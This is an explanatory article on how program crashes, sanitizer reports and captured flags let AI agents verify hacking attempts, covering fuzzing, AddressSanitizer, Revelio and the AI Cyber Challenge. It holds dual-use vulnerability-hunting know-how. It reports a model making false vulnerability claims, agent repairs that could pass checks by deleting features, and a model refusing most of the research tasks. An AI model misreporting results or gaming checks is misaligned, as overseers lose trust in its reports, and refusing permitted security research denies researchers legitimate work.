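# Program crashes, captured flags and working exploits as automatic checks on AI hacking

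## Why sceptics say language models need an outside checker

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works towards a goal in many steps. Researchers now ask agents to hack, which means finding a flaw in a program and using it to make the program do what its owner forbids. Unlike most ambitious projects, an attack on a program either works or fails, and running the program often shows which within seconds. Running the program can therefore serve as a **verifier**, a procedure outside the language model that accepts or rejects what the model proposes.

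Verifiers matter because of a sceptical argument about how little language models can do without them. Put as three premises, it runs:

1. Language models lack a reliable **world model** (an internal representation that lets an agent predict what its actions will cause), and so they cannot verify their own plans.
2. Pairing a language model with other software repairs this only where a sound verifier or a simulator exists.
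3. Dangerous domains lack one.

If all three hold, a language model may embarrass its owner, but it cannot carry a harmful project through to the end.

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has argued the first two premises at length, but the third goes beyond the group's work. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, infer from language models' bad planning that the rush into agents should worry people, since acting without being able to plan invites unpleasant consequences. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who now runs a company that builds world models, makes a similar argument. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He said that almost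 no present agent can predict the outcome of its actions, and that this "might be dangerous". His concern is that agents will blunder, whereas the third premise is meant to calm the fear of an agent that competently pursues a harmful end. On that subject, Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, offers only a joke in a footnote that one could stymie GPT-4 with a simple planning problem if it ever went rogue.

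### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati comes from automated planning, a field in which every rule of a problem is written down. In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. A file in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), lists each action with its preconditions and effects, and a second file gives the starting position and the goal. A plan is a list of actions. A program called VAL checks a plan by stepping through it. For each action, VAL tests whether the preconditions hold and, if they do, updates the position. At the end, it compares the position with the goal. If block A sits on block B and the plan starts by picking up B, VAL rejects the plan at the first action.

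LLM-Modulo is the group's name for a design that pairs a language model with such a verifier. A user supplies the problem, the model guesses a plan, and critics check it. Each critic is a program that tests one aspect of the plan. A critic may need the plan in its own format, and the language model can do most of that translation, which it does well. Hard critics, such as VAL, a budget limit or a unit test, check correctness. Soft critics assess style and may themselves be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the user. If one rejects it, the feedback can be just an instruction to try again or a list of every fault, and some critics can propose a repair. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model keeps guessing until a plan passes or it reaches the limit on rounds.

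This inner loop deliberately excludes people. Someone who keeps prompting a model until it gets the answer right can usually recognise a correct answer, and Kambhampati compares the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the questioner.

Kambhampati argues that a language model does not judge correctness when it checks an answer. It retrieves a plausible verdict from a vast and unreliable memory, the same way it retrieves answers. Checking is often easier than solving, but he says this idea comes from the theory of computation and applies to systems that really compute their answers, so it gives no reason to expect a language model to check answers better than it produces them. His group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the solver must colour points so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing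 them. Letting it criticise its own attempts lowered the final score, because it failed to recognise correct colourings that it had produced by luck.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic, has argued for some 25 years that AI should combine neural networks with conventional symbolic programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and credits its success to the conventional hand-written logic around the model. His view is close to the hopeful form of the second premise, that ordinary software can supply reliability that the network lacks.

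### The planning results, then and since

The 2024 figures are out of date, but they show what the loop contributed. On its own, GPT-4 produced plans that ran without error and reached the goal about 12% of the time, averaged over the test domains. In Blocksworld, with one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, it solved 26. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with VAL in the loop and up to 15 rounds of criticism, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in a package-delivery domain, but only about 10% in the renamed Blocksworld. VAL was just as accurate there, but it received very few good plans to accept.

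In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati used PlanBench, their own benchmark, to test OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They found a very large improvement over earlier models, but o1 was still far from solving the benchmark. Gemini-3-flash has since averaged about 97% on PlanBench with no outside help, according to a comparison in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a 2025 paper on planning with teams of agents.

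Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks, and allowed the models no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Its lead was uneven. In Rovers, a domain about planetary vehicles, it solved 16 tasks, while one older planner solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the planners. Still, these results contradict the flat claim that language models cannot plan.

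There is also evidence against the sceptics' claim about self-checking. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, improved its accuracy in Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% by criticising its own plans without a verifier. The prompt told the model to check each action's preconditions in turn and write out the resulting state, which is roughly what VAL does, but in prose. On a harder delivery problem, the same method raised accuracy only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve in Blocksworld.

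More of the first premise still holds than these scores suggest, for two reasons. First, the model in each of these experiments received a complete and correct description of its world in about a page of PDDL. Nobody can give an agent such a description of a hospital or a large piece of undocumented software, and models still make mistakes where the constraints are looser and more numerous. On *PlanningBench* (2026), which marks each plan against a checklist, the best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, satisfied 92% of the items on average but the whole list in only 63% of cases. A plan that is nearly right is often worthless. Second, a model offers no guarantee that its plans are valid, even where it does well. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and threw out the invalid ones. Without VAL, a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have known which of its answers to trust.

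In the Audible podcast *Reasoning Models and Planning*, Kambhampati discusses the possible explanation that the improvement came from developers moving the verifier into post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model. If that is right, some of the outside checking happened before anyone asked the model a question.

### Sound, complete and cheap

Planning researchers call a verifier **sound** if it never accepts a false claim and **complete** if it never rejects or misses a true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. LLM-Modulo's soundness comes from its hard critics, however good or bad the language model's guesses are. The loop's completeness depends on the language model, which must propose a correct candidate before a critic can accept it.

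The meanings of "sound" and "complete" depend on the claim being checked, and in security the claim is usually that something is broken. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes from a project that supports automated theorem proving, defines the terms for this kind of claim. A complete verifier finds every fault, and a sound one reports only real faults. The notes rank completeness higher, as they must for anyone who wants to certify that a proof has no holes. Software defenders also need completeness most, but an attacker who needs only one way in can use a check that misses most of a program's flaws, as long as the flaws it reports are real.

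The third property is **low effort**, which here means that one check takes far less effort than finding the thing to be checked, and little enough that an agent can run thousands. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists features of tasks that lend themselves to AI training. Several of them describe this property, including that a check takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, and that the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution with little noise. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who adds the condition that one can reset the environment and start again.

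Wei also gives an example that makes the third premise plausible: proposing a new diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it does people any good takes years. Plans to do harm in the physical world look more like the diet than like Blocksworld, because trials are slow and cost money, other people may notice them, and a failed trial can't be reset. Software is easier to check. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, puts coding first among the tasks where checking is easier than solving, because one can compile the code and run it. Yang qualifies this with "to an extent" for larger systems, since unit tests cover only what their author thought of. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, suspects that Anthropic oversold the hacking skill of its Mythos model, but grants that the model may wreak havoc even if it is unreliable outside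 domains like coding and mathematics. So one can doubt that language models are generally intelligent and still reject the third premise.

### Finding a witness and checking one

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute with a pencil. Finding those two numbers from their product, 8,051, takes longer. The obvious method is to try the primes in order, and twenty-two of them fail before 83 succeeds. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the gap becomes enormous. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on this gap, because the widely used RSA encryption scheme is safe only as long as nobody can factor such numbers.

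The pair 83 and 97 is a **witness**, a concrete object that proves a claim when someone checks it. Here the claim is that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the source of the pair or knowing how it was found. The proof holds even if the pair was a lucky guess or came from a language model that is wrong nine times in ten. Failing to find a witness is much weaker evidence. Someone who has tried dividing 8,051 by 2, 3 and 5 without success still knows almost nothing about whether it is prime. Similarly, an input that crashes a program proves that the program has a fault, but a thousand harmless inputs don't prove that it has none.

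Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This removes nearly all the work of finding the factors but doesn't change the work of checking them. If language models make a difference to hacking, much of it should likewise come from better guesses, tested by a check that was already easy.

### Four checks on an attack

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. Suppose an image viewer mishandles pictures whose stated size is wrong. A picture file that triggers this flaw every time, usually crashing the viewer, is a **proof of vulnerability**. An **exploit** is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as reading another person's documents. The flaw is a **zero-day** as long as the viewer's maintainers do not know about it. It becomes an **n-day**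 once it is public and they have issued a fix, though attackers can still use it on any machine without the fix.

Much of the search for such flaws was automated long before language models. **Fuzzing** means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for faults. A **harness** is the small program that feeds those inputs to the part of the software being tested. A **cyber reasoning system** finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes fully automatically.

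Four kinds of evidence can tell an agent, or the people testing it, that it has succeeded.

- **Crash:** the program stops abnormally, usually because the operating system has caught it doing something it may not do.
- **Sanitizer report:** checking code, which the developer adds when compiling the program, stops it and reports that it has broken a rule about memory or arithmetic.
- **Captured flag:** the tester hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack can read it, and compares it with the string that the agent hands in.
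- **Working shell:** the agent obtains a command prompt on the target machine and shows that it can run commands there.

Each of these checks reliably supports only a narrow claim. A crash proves that a particular input stops a particular program, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. Getting a shell proves much more, but it is also harder.

### Running the program as a simulation

The second premise is compatible with checks like these. Kambhampati and colleagues say a critic need not reason from a formal model and can be a simulator instead. They reviewed earlier claims that language models verify their own work and found that, in some cases, a simulator or simple calls to the computer's operating system had done the verifying. Their reservation is that "someone has to write that simulator too". This is a serious obstacle in most domains but hardly one in software, because the program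 itself serves as the simulator and has already been written.

A processor running an exact copy of a program carries out the same instructions as it would on the original, given the same input. A flight simulator, by contrast, relies on equations about air and metal, and its predictions are wrong if the equations are. LeCun calls for a system that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. An agent with a copy of its target doesn't need this prediction, because it can perform the action on the copy and observe the resulting state. Running the copy corrects any mistakes the language model makes about the program.

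The test is exact only for one build, meaning the executable file that a compiler produced from the source code with particular options, in one configuration of settings, libraries, operating system and hardware. Another compiler may arrange memory differently, and an administrator may have switched off the faulty feature. Two runs can differ even on the same machine, because some programs depend on timing and modern operating systems deliberately shuffle where things sit in memory, so a careful tester repeats the run. Testing a copy also reveals nothing about what surrounds the original, such as the firewall in front of it or the person who reads its logs. A sanitizer adds checking code to the program, so testers who use one are testing a different build from the one that users run.

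## How fuzzing and sanitizers turn a fault into a report

A fuzzer may try more than a thousand slightly damaged inputs a second without predicting what any of them will do. AI agents that look for vulnerabilities now rely on many of the same tools to check their results.

### The fuzzing loop

The best-known fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they track which parts of the program each input reaches. To make this possible, a compiler adds a counter at every branch, a point where the program can go one way or another. The fuzzer begins with a few sample inputs, such as ordinary picture files for an image viewer, and then repeats five steps:

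1. Choose one of the saved inputs at random.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a stretch or copying in a piece of another input.
3. Run the harness on the result and record which branches the program takes.
4. If the program reached new code, add the input to the saved collection.
5. If the program faulted, save the input separately as a candidate proof of vulnerability.

Step 4 makes the loop better than blind guessing. Suppose the viewer accepts a file only if its first four bytes have particular values, and checks them one at a time. A blind guess has one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, of getting all four right, so at 1,000 runs a second guessing takes about 50 days on average. When an input gets the next byte right, it passes one more branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If every mutation falls on the byte that matters, the fuzzer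 needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or roughly one second. Real fuzzers take longer because they must also find the right place to mutate. If a program compares all four bytes in a single step, getting one byte right reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep that input.

Fuzzers differ in what they count as new code. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two of the most popular, AFL and LibFuzzer. AFL saves an input that takes a new branch or takes a familiar one sufficiently more often than before. LibFuzzer applies a similar test, but by default it stops at the first crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects.

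### A write one byte past a buffer

Step 5 depends on noticing the fault, and many faults don't cause a crash. C and C++, the languages of most browsers and file-reading libraries, let a program compute a memory address and write to it without any check. Suppose the image viewer reserves a buffer of 16 bytes but writes 17 because the file gives the wrong size. The language forbids the last write, but an ordinary build doesn't enforce the rule. The operating system protects memory only in whole pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the seventeenth byte is almost always on a page that the viewer may use. If that byte is unused padding, nothing happens. If it holds part of another value, the viewer may draw the wrong colour, or crash a minute later in a correct function. A fuzzer that detects only crashes will often discard the input.

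Sanitizers close much of this gap. *AddressSanitizer*, a 2012 Google paper by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, explains how the most widely used sanitizer checks memory.

AddressSanitizer sets aside one eighth of the program's address space as **shadow memory**, a map of which bytes the program may touch. Each byte of the map describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. A value of 0 means that all eight are usable, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *k* are, and a negative value means that none is. The tool finds the right entry by simple arithmetic:

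shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

">> 3" means dividing by 8 and dropping the remainder. The offset is a constant that puts the map in an unused region. Before each read or write, the compiler inserts a few instructions that look up the entry *k*. If *k* is 0, a read or write of up to eight bytes goes ahead. Otherwise, the program stops with a report if the remainder of the address after division by 8, plus the number of bytes accessed, is greater than *k*.

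The map is useful only if there is forbidden ground for an overrun to land on. AddressSanitizer therefore replaces the standard function that hands out memory with one that surrounds every allocation with a **redzone**, a strip of at least 32 bytes that it marks as unusable, or "poisoned". The compiler puts similar strips around local and global variables. If the viewer's buffer starts at address 4,096, the map looks like this:

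| Addresses | Contents | Shadow byte | Place in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 to 4,103 | first half of the buffer | 0 | offset + 512 |
| 4,104 to 4,111 | second half of the buffer | 0 | offset + 513 |
| 4,112 to 4,119 | start of the redzone | negative | offset + 514 |

The program looks up a zero for each of the first 16 writes and carries it out. The seventeenth write is to address 4,112, which has remainder 0. Since 0 + 1 is greater than any negative number, the program stops just before that write.

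The same test works for a buffer that doesn't fill its last group of eight. With 13 bytes, the second shadow byte would be 5. The thirteenth byte has remainder 4, and 4 + 1 is not greater than 5, so the program may use it. The fourteenth has remainder 5, so trying to use it stops the program. Older tools that placed each buffer beside a forbidden page could miss an overrun this small. They also used a lot of memory. When Serebryany and colleagues tried one of them, Duma, it ran out of memory on 12 of 18 benchmark programs.

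Another common fault is using a buffer after freeing it, when the same memory may already hold something else. AddressSanitizer poisons the whole freed buffer and puts it in **quarantine**, a queue of 256 megabytes by default, so that the memory is not reused for some time. Any use of it in the meantime triggers a report. Serebryany's (2011) slides about the tool show that such a report begins with the kind of fault, the address that the program touched and the position of the offending instruction. The tool also records the chains of function calls that allocated and freed the memory, so that a programmer can trace the mistake.

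AddressSanitizer's checks slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average and raised their memory use 3.4 times. Valgrind, an established tool that catches a partly different set of faults, slowed them about twentyfold. This difference matters for fuzzing because a fuzzer can try fewer inputs in the same time when the program runs more slowly. In its first ten months of use on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, AddressSanitizer found over 300 previously unknown bugs, 210 of which were uses of freed memory.

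### Arithmetic and uninitialised memory

Many memory faults begin with an arithmetic error. For example, a program might store a picture's size in pixels as a 32-bit number. A picture of 65,536 by 65,536 has 2³² pixels, one more than the largest value the number can hold, so the result wraps round to 0. The program then reserves far too little memory and later overruns it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports this type of error where the calculation overflows, but only for signed numbers, because the C language allows unsigned numbers to wrap. It also reports other errors, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has.

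A third tool detects the use of memory that a program has reserved but never filled. Such memory contains whatever was there before, which may be part of someone's password. *MemorySanitizer*, by Stepanov and Serebryany, describes a tool of the same name that marks each unfilled bit. Copying unfilled memory is usually harmless, so the tool copies the marks along with the data and reports an error only when the program uses the value. Programs take 2.5 times as long to run with it and use twice as much memory. Testers normally compile a separate build for it because it doesn't work together with AddressSanitizer.

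### From a report to a verdict

When a language model proposes the input, its account of the result is poor evidence, because it may misread a log or mistake an old crash for a new one. The remedy is to run the input again without the model. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that does this. One language model reads source files and lists suspected memory faults. For each of the most promising ones, a stronger model tries to build an input that triggers the fault, with up to five tests against a sanitizer build. When the stronger model submits an input, an ordinary program runs the target on it in a fresh process and looks for the sanitizer's report. Revelio counts a suspected fault as confirmed only if the report appears again.

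This last step matters even when the model could have run the check itself. Hou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same validation tool and a plain instruction to find all memory faults in ten projects. It found 6, but a third of its claims failed when the researchers checked them. With more detailed instructions it found 11, and 31% of its claims still failed. The same model found 14 and made no false claims when it ran inside the full Revelio system. Access to the validation tool was therefore not enough to prevent false claims, and the surrounding program had to withhold every claim that failed the check.

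The zero needs careful reading because Revelio submits only findings that have passed much the same test that the researchers use to score it. The zero does show that the second run gave the same answer as the first. Revelio found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven widely used projects. The researchers also validated these by hand, and the maintainers fixed 10 of them within about two weeks.

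A benchmark built on known vulnerabilities can require a specific crash rather than accept any crash. In *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents receive a program, a description of a flaw and the sanitizer's report on it, and must produce an input that reproduces the flaw. The input passes if the sanitizer reports the right kind of fault in the expected place. The best agent solved 18% of the 200 tasks, but it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Lee and colleagues attributed the low score partly to the precision that such inputs require, often down to the single byte, and partly to the agents' failure to use a debugger. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition between cyber reasoning systems, also uses sanitizers to decide whether a vulnerability is real.

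To build the benchmark, Lee and colleagues started with 898 published flaws that had sanitizer reports, and used a team of agents to try to compile each program, trigger the flaw and repair it. The agents completed all three steps for only 200 flaws. Old bug reports often lack a working input, and earlier research cited in the paper found that even detailed instructions fail more than half the time unless the compiler options, library versions and operating system match exactly. For each of the 200 flaws, the researchers checked that the input triggered a sanitizer report before the repair but not after it. This comparison links the report to a particular flaw, which a crash alone cannot do.

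A fuzzer can produce a thousand crashing inputs from one mistake, so testers without a known flaw to compare against have to work out which reports are duplicates. The usual method relies on the stack trace, a list of the functions that were active when the program stopped, with the innermost first. If two reports show the same kind of fault and the same top few entries, or frames, the testers group them together. This takes little computation but is imprecise. It may split one flaw into several groups if the program can reach it by several routes, and it may combine two flaws if both cause faults in a shared copying function.

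Revelio removes duplicates before it has any crashes to compare. It looks for suspected flaws that involve overlapping lines of code and the same category of weakness, then asks a language model whether they share a root cause. So even when every report is reliable, the count of separate flaws depends on judgement, in this case partly the model's.

### What a report proves

A reproduced report proves that this build broke this rule on this input, which serves as the witness.

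AddressSanitizer's reports are almost always correct on that narrow claim. Serebryany and colleagues state that it has no false positives, although they had to remove some first. To save time, the compiler sometimes merged the reads of two small fields into one wider read that ran past the end of the structure, and the sanitizer then reported an error in a correct program. They partly disabled that optimization. A few low-level functions also read out of bounds on purpose, so programmers can exempt them. Chromium needed one such exemption.

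A sanitizer report does not establish that an attacker can do anything with the fault. In the build that people use, the seventeenth byte may fall on padding and change nothing. The harness may also have called an internal function with data that the complete program would have rejected earlier. Hou and colleagues try to exclude such cases by using only the harnesses that each project supplies, assuming that these represent what an outsider can reach. That assumption is reasonable for a harness that the maintainers wrote carefully, but a sanitizer cannot check it.

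An attacker may be unable to exploit a fault even if they can reach it. Revelio also found 16 cases in which a program tried to use a null pointer, which typically just crashes the program. Hou and colleagues reported those as ordinary bugs. They reported 19 other findings as vulnerabilities and rated about half of them as low severity, such as a way to make a program crash. The ratings under CVSS, the industry's standard scoring scheme, were higher, with two critical, five high and twelve moderate. One of the critical findings was a read just past the end of a string in OpenEXR, a library for image files. A sanitizer can confirm that read, but judging its severity requires knowing where people use the library and what lies next to the string in memory.

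### Why silence proves nothing

If a sanitizer reports nothing, either the program broke no rule that the tool checks or the tool missed a violation. AddressSanitizer can miss a write that lands far beyond its buffer, because the write may jump over the redzone into another valid allocation, which the map marks with a zero as safe to access. It can also miss the use of a freed buffer if the program has since freed and allocated enough memory to push that buffer out of quarantine. It misses some accesses that straddle the end of a buffer at an unusual alignment, and it doesn't check system libraries compiled without it. Larger redzones and a longer quarantine help, but they use more memory.

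A bigger limitation than these gaps is that a sanitizer checks only what the program does on the inputs somebody tries, so it misses a flaw in a branch that no input has reached. It also misses the many flaws that break no rule about memory or arithmetic, such as a missing password check.

The same weakness affects automatic tests of repairs. In SEC-bench, a repair passes if the program compiles and the original input no longer triggers the sanitizer. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting the faulty feature, or by blocking that one input while similar inputs still trigger the flaw. The researchers checked their own reference repairs by hand for such shortcuts, but the automatic score for agents uses only the two conditions. The best repair result, 34%, is therefore weaker evidence than the 18% for reproducing flaws, because a reproduced flaw is confirmed by a sanitizer report, while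 a repair is judged partly by the absence of one.

### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk found that adding machines to try more inputs helps much less than one might expect. A team with twice as many machines can find the same bugs twice as fast, but the number of machines it needs grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs it wants to find in a fixed time.

A simple model explains why. Suppose a fuzzer draws inputs at random and each has probability *pᵢ* of exposing flaw *i*. After *n* inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

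S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The term (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* inputs miss flaw *i*. If one input in 1,000 exposes a flaw, 1,000 inputs have about a 63% chance of finding it. If only one in 10,000 does, the same chance takes 10,000 inputs, and a flaw ten times rarer takes 100,000. The fuzzer finds the common flaws early, so the remaining flaws are rare and take many more inputs to find.

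Böhme and Falk tested the pattern on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of crashes and newly reached branches, though in some programs the gains shrank with each doubling. They simulated thousands of machines by recording when each discovery happened on ordinary hardware, then dividing the times to imitate a faster fuzzer. This assumes that the machines share their results without losing any time. The procedure guarantees the linear speed-up for known bugs, but not the exponential growth in machines needed to find new ones. Real machines would do worse because they lose time to coordination.

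The result is partly reassuring for defenders. In one of the paper's illustrations, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most five others. That limit depends on using the same fuzzer, because a different way of choosing inputs changes the probability of finding each bug. Someone who can read the code may easily find a flaw that random mutation exposes once in a trillion tries.

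### Harnesses and better guesses

A fuzzer also can't find faults in code that no harness calls, because that code never runs. Kambhampati's remark that someone has to write the simulator applies here on a small scale, because the program already exists but the harness may not. Since 2023 Google has used language models to write harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz. Lee and colleagues list harness writing among tasks more challenging than the two in their benchmark. A bad harness can also produce misleading reports. If a function's documentation forbids an empty argument and the harness passes one anyway, the sanitizer will accurately report a fault, but the harness will have caused it.

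A language model can also improve the guesses, as Revelio did for OpenEXR. Every release of the affected major version had contained a faulty read for ten years, and OSS-Fuzz had tested the library for six. To reach the fault, an input has to pass the file format's structural checks, contain one text entry longer than 255 bytes and follow it with an entry that is almost empty. A fuzzer could produce this combination by chance, but each condition makes that less likely. Revelio found a missing length check in the source code, worked out which conditions led there, and built a file that met them. AddressSanitizer then confirmed the fault just as it would have for a fuzzer's input.

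The seven projects in that trial had been in OSS-Fuzz for five to eight years. Revelio took about an hour on each and found 19 vulnerabilities in total, for about $300 in model fees. No fuzzer was run on the same budget, so the trial doesn't establish how much cheaper the model's guesses are than fuzzing. But it strongly suggests that some of the flaws left after years of fuzzing were inexpensive to find.

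Hou and colleagues ran a larger comparison with other agents on 100 projects from the CyberGym benchmark, each with one known flaw. They told every system which file contained the flaw, which made the task easier than a real search.

| System | Models | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share of claims that failed | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | 0% | 69% |
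| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7, partly 4.6 | 55 | 49% | 53% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 39 | 60% | 39% |
| Sorcar | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 28% | 31% |

The Claude Code row mixes two models because Opus 4.7 refused about 60% of the tasks on safety grounds, so the researchers fell back on its predecessor. Memorised answers probably don't explain Revelio's lead. With web search switched off, Revelio found nine of ten vulnerabilities that became public after every model in the experiment had been released, and the next best system found seven.

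The sanitizer's results in these experiments depended heavily on the model that supplied its inputs. On ten CyberGym projects, Revelio found 17 vulnerabilities when Sonnet 4.6 built the inputs, but only 3 when the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did that job too. The same thing happened with VAL in the renamed Blocksworld. Revelio's samples are small, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Allowing ten attempts at each input instead of five lowered the count from 17 to 13, which is more likely due to chance than to the extra attempts. But the drop from 17 to 3 is large, and the sanitizer check was the same in both cases.

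## The AI Cyber Challenge: language models joined to fuzzers

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition between cyber reasoning systems that ended in August 2025. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held it with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, as a successor to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final, and their systems searched for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Researchers later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, so the contest offers a better comparison with fuzzing than the Revelio trial, which had no fuzzer running on the same budget.

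Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the source code of all seven systems, the competition's database, and discussions with the teams and organisers. It is the fullest account of the event, but it is hardly independent, since its authors include members of competing teams and staff of a company that helped organise the contest.

### Seven systems and 143 hours

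In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help allowed. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, the machines could use the internet only to reach approved models and the resources needed to build the system.

The 48 scored tasks came from 24 open-source programs, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest was libexif, a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines, and the largest was Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million lines. In 16 tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and the systems had 12 hours. In the other 32 they received a recent change to the code and had 6 hours to find any flaws it had introduced. Some tasks contained no planted flaw. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no language model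 could have memorised the answers.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points. A patch, meaning a change to the source code that removes the flaw, earned up to 6, because it saves a developer more work. A system could earn another point by judging correctly whether an alarm from some other tool was real, and up to 7 by linking the proof, patch and alarm that belonged to the same flaw. Linking them wrongly cost points. For everything except these bundles, the reward shrank with time:

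score = weight × (½ + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch submitted three hours into a twelve-hour task was therefore worth 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points, and one submitted at the deadline was worth 3.

The organisers then multiplied each task's total by a factor that depended on *r*, the share of the system's submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The scoring rule left plenty of room for guessing. A system that was right 90% of the time lost 0.01% of its points, while one that was right 50% of the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%. Redundant patches counted as errors, but repeated proofs of the same flaw did not, so every team submitted proofs as soon as it had them.

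| Team | Final score | Total spending | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 100% of 43 | 84% of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 90% of 31 | 79% of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 62% of 55 | 32% of 63 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 80% of 35 | 23% of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 90% of 31 | 100% of 11 |
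| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 91% of 45 | 75% of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 100% of 1 | 33% of 3 |

Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have scored 16.3 more points and finished second. The ranking is a poor guide to how well each design finds flaws, because much of the gap in scores came from systems that broke down. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in all, and probably filled the disks of Trail of Bits and Theori, which scored little afterwards. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Learning what language models contributed requires looking at individual flaws.

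### Two ways to propose an input

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six used a language model to write starting inputs for them. The model reads the harness, works out which file format the program takes and usually writes a short Python script that produces suitable files. Some systems also prompted the model when the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, to get an input that would reach more. Shellphish also had a model mark values inside the program that were worth tracking, so that the fuzzer could detect progress even when an input reached no new branch.

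Five teams also used language models to build bug-triggering inputs directly. In most of these systems, a first stage lists suspicious places in the code, with help from conventional analysis tools, and discards the unlikely ones. Theori ranked these candidates by the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, a measure of confidence that takes little computation. An agent then tries to build an input for each remaining candidate. Besides the code, it may see the chain of function calls that leads to the suspect line, the logs of earlier attempts and the output of a debugger. Three teams divided this job between two agents, one that gets the program to reach the suspect line and another that makes it fail there.

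The two methods exchange results. Suppose a model identifies a possible bug in how an image viewer handles a rare kind of compressed picture, and writes a file that reaches the right function without causing a fault. The file doesn't prove the bug exists, but it may be an excellent starting point for a fuzzer, which can try thousands of variations on it. Five teams passed their models' attempts, including the failed ones, to their fuzzers. Three also sent results in the other direction, giving their agents data on which code the fuzzers had reached, and inputs that reached a suspect line without causing a fault there.

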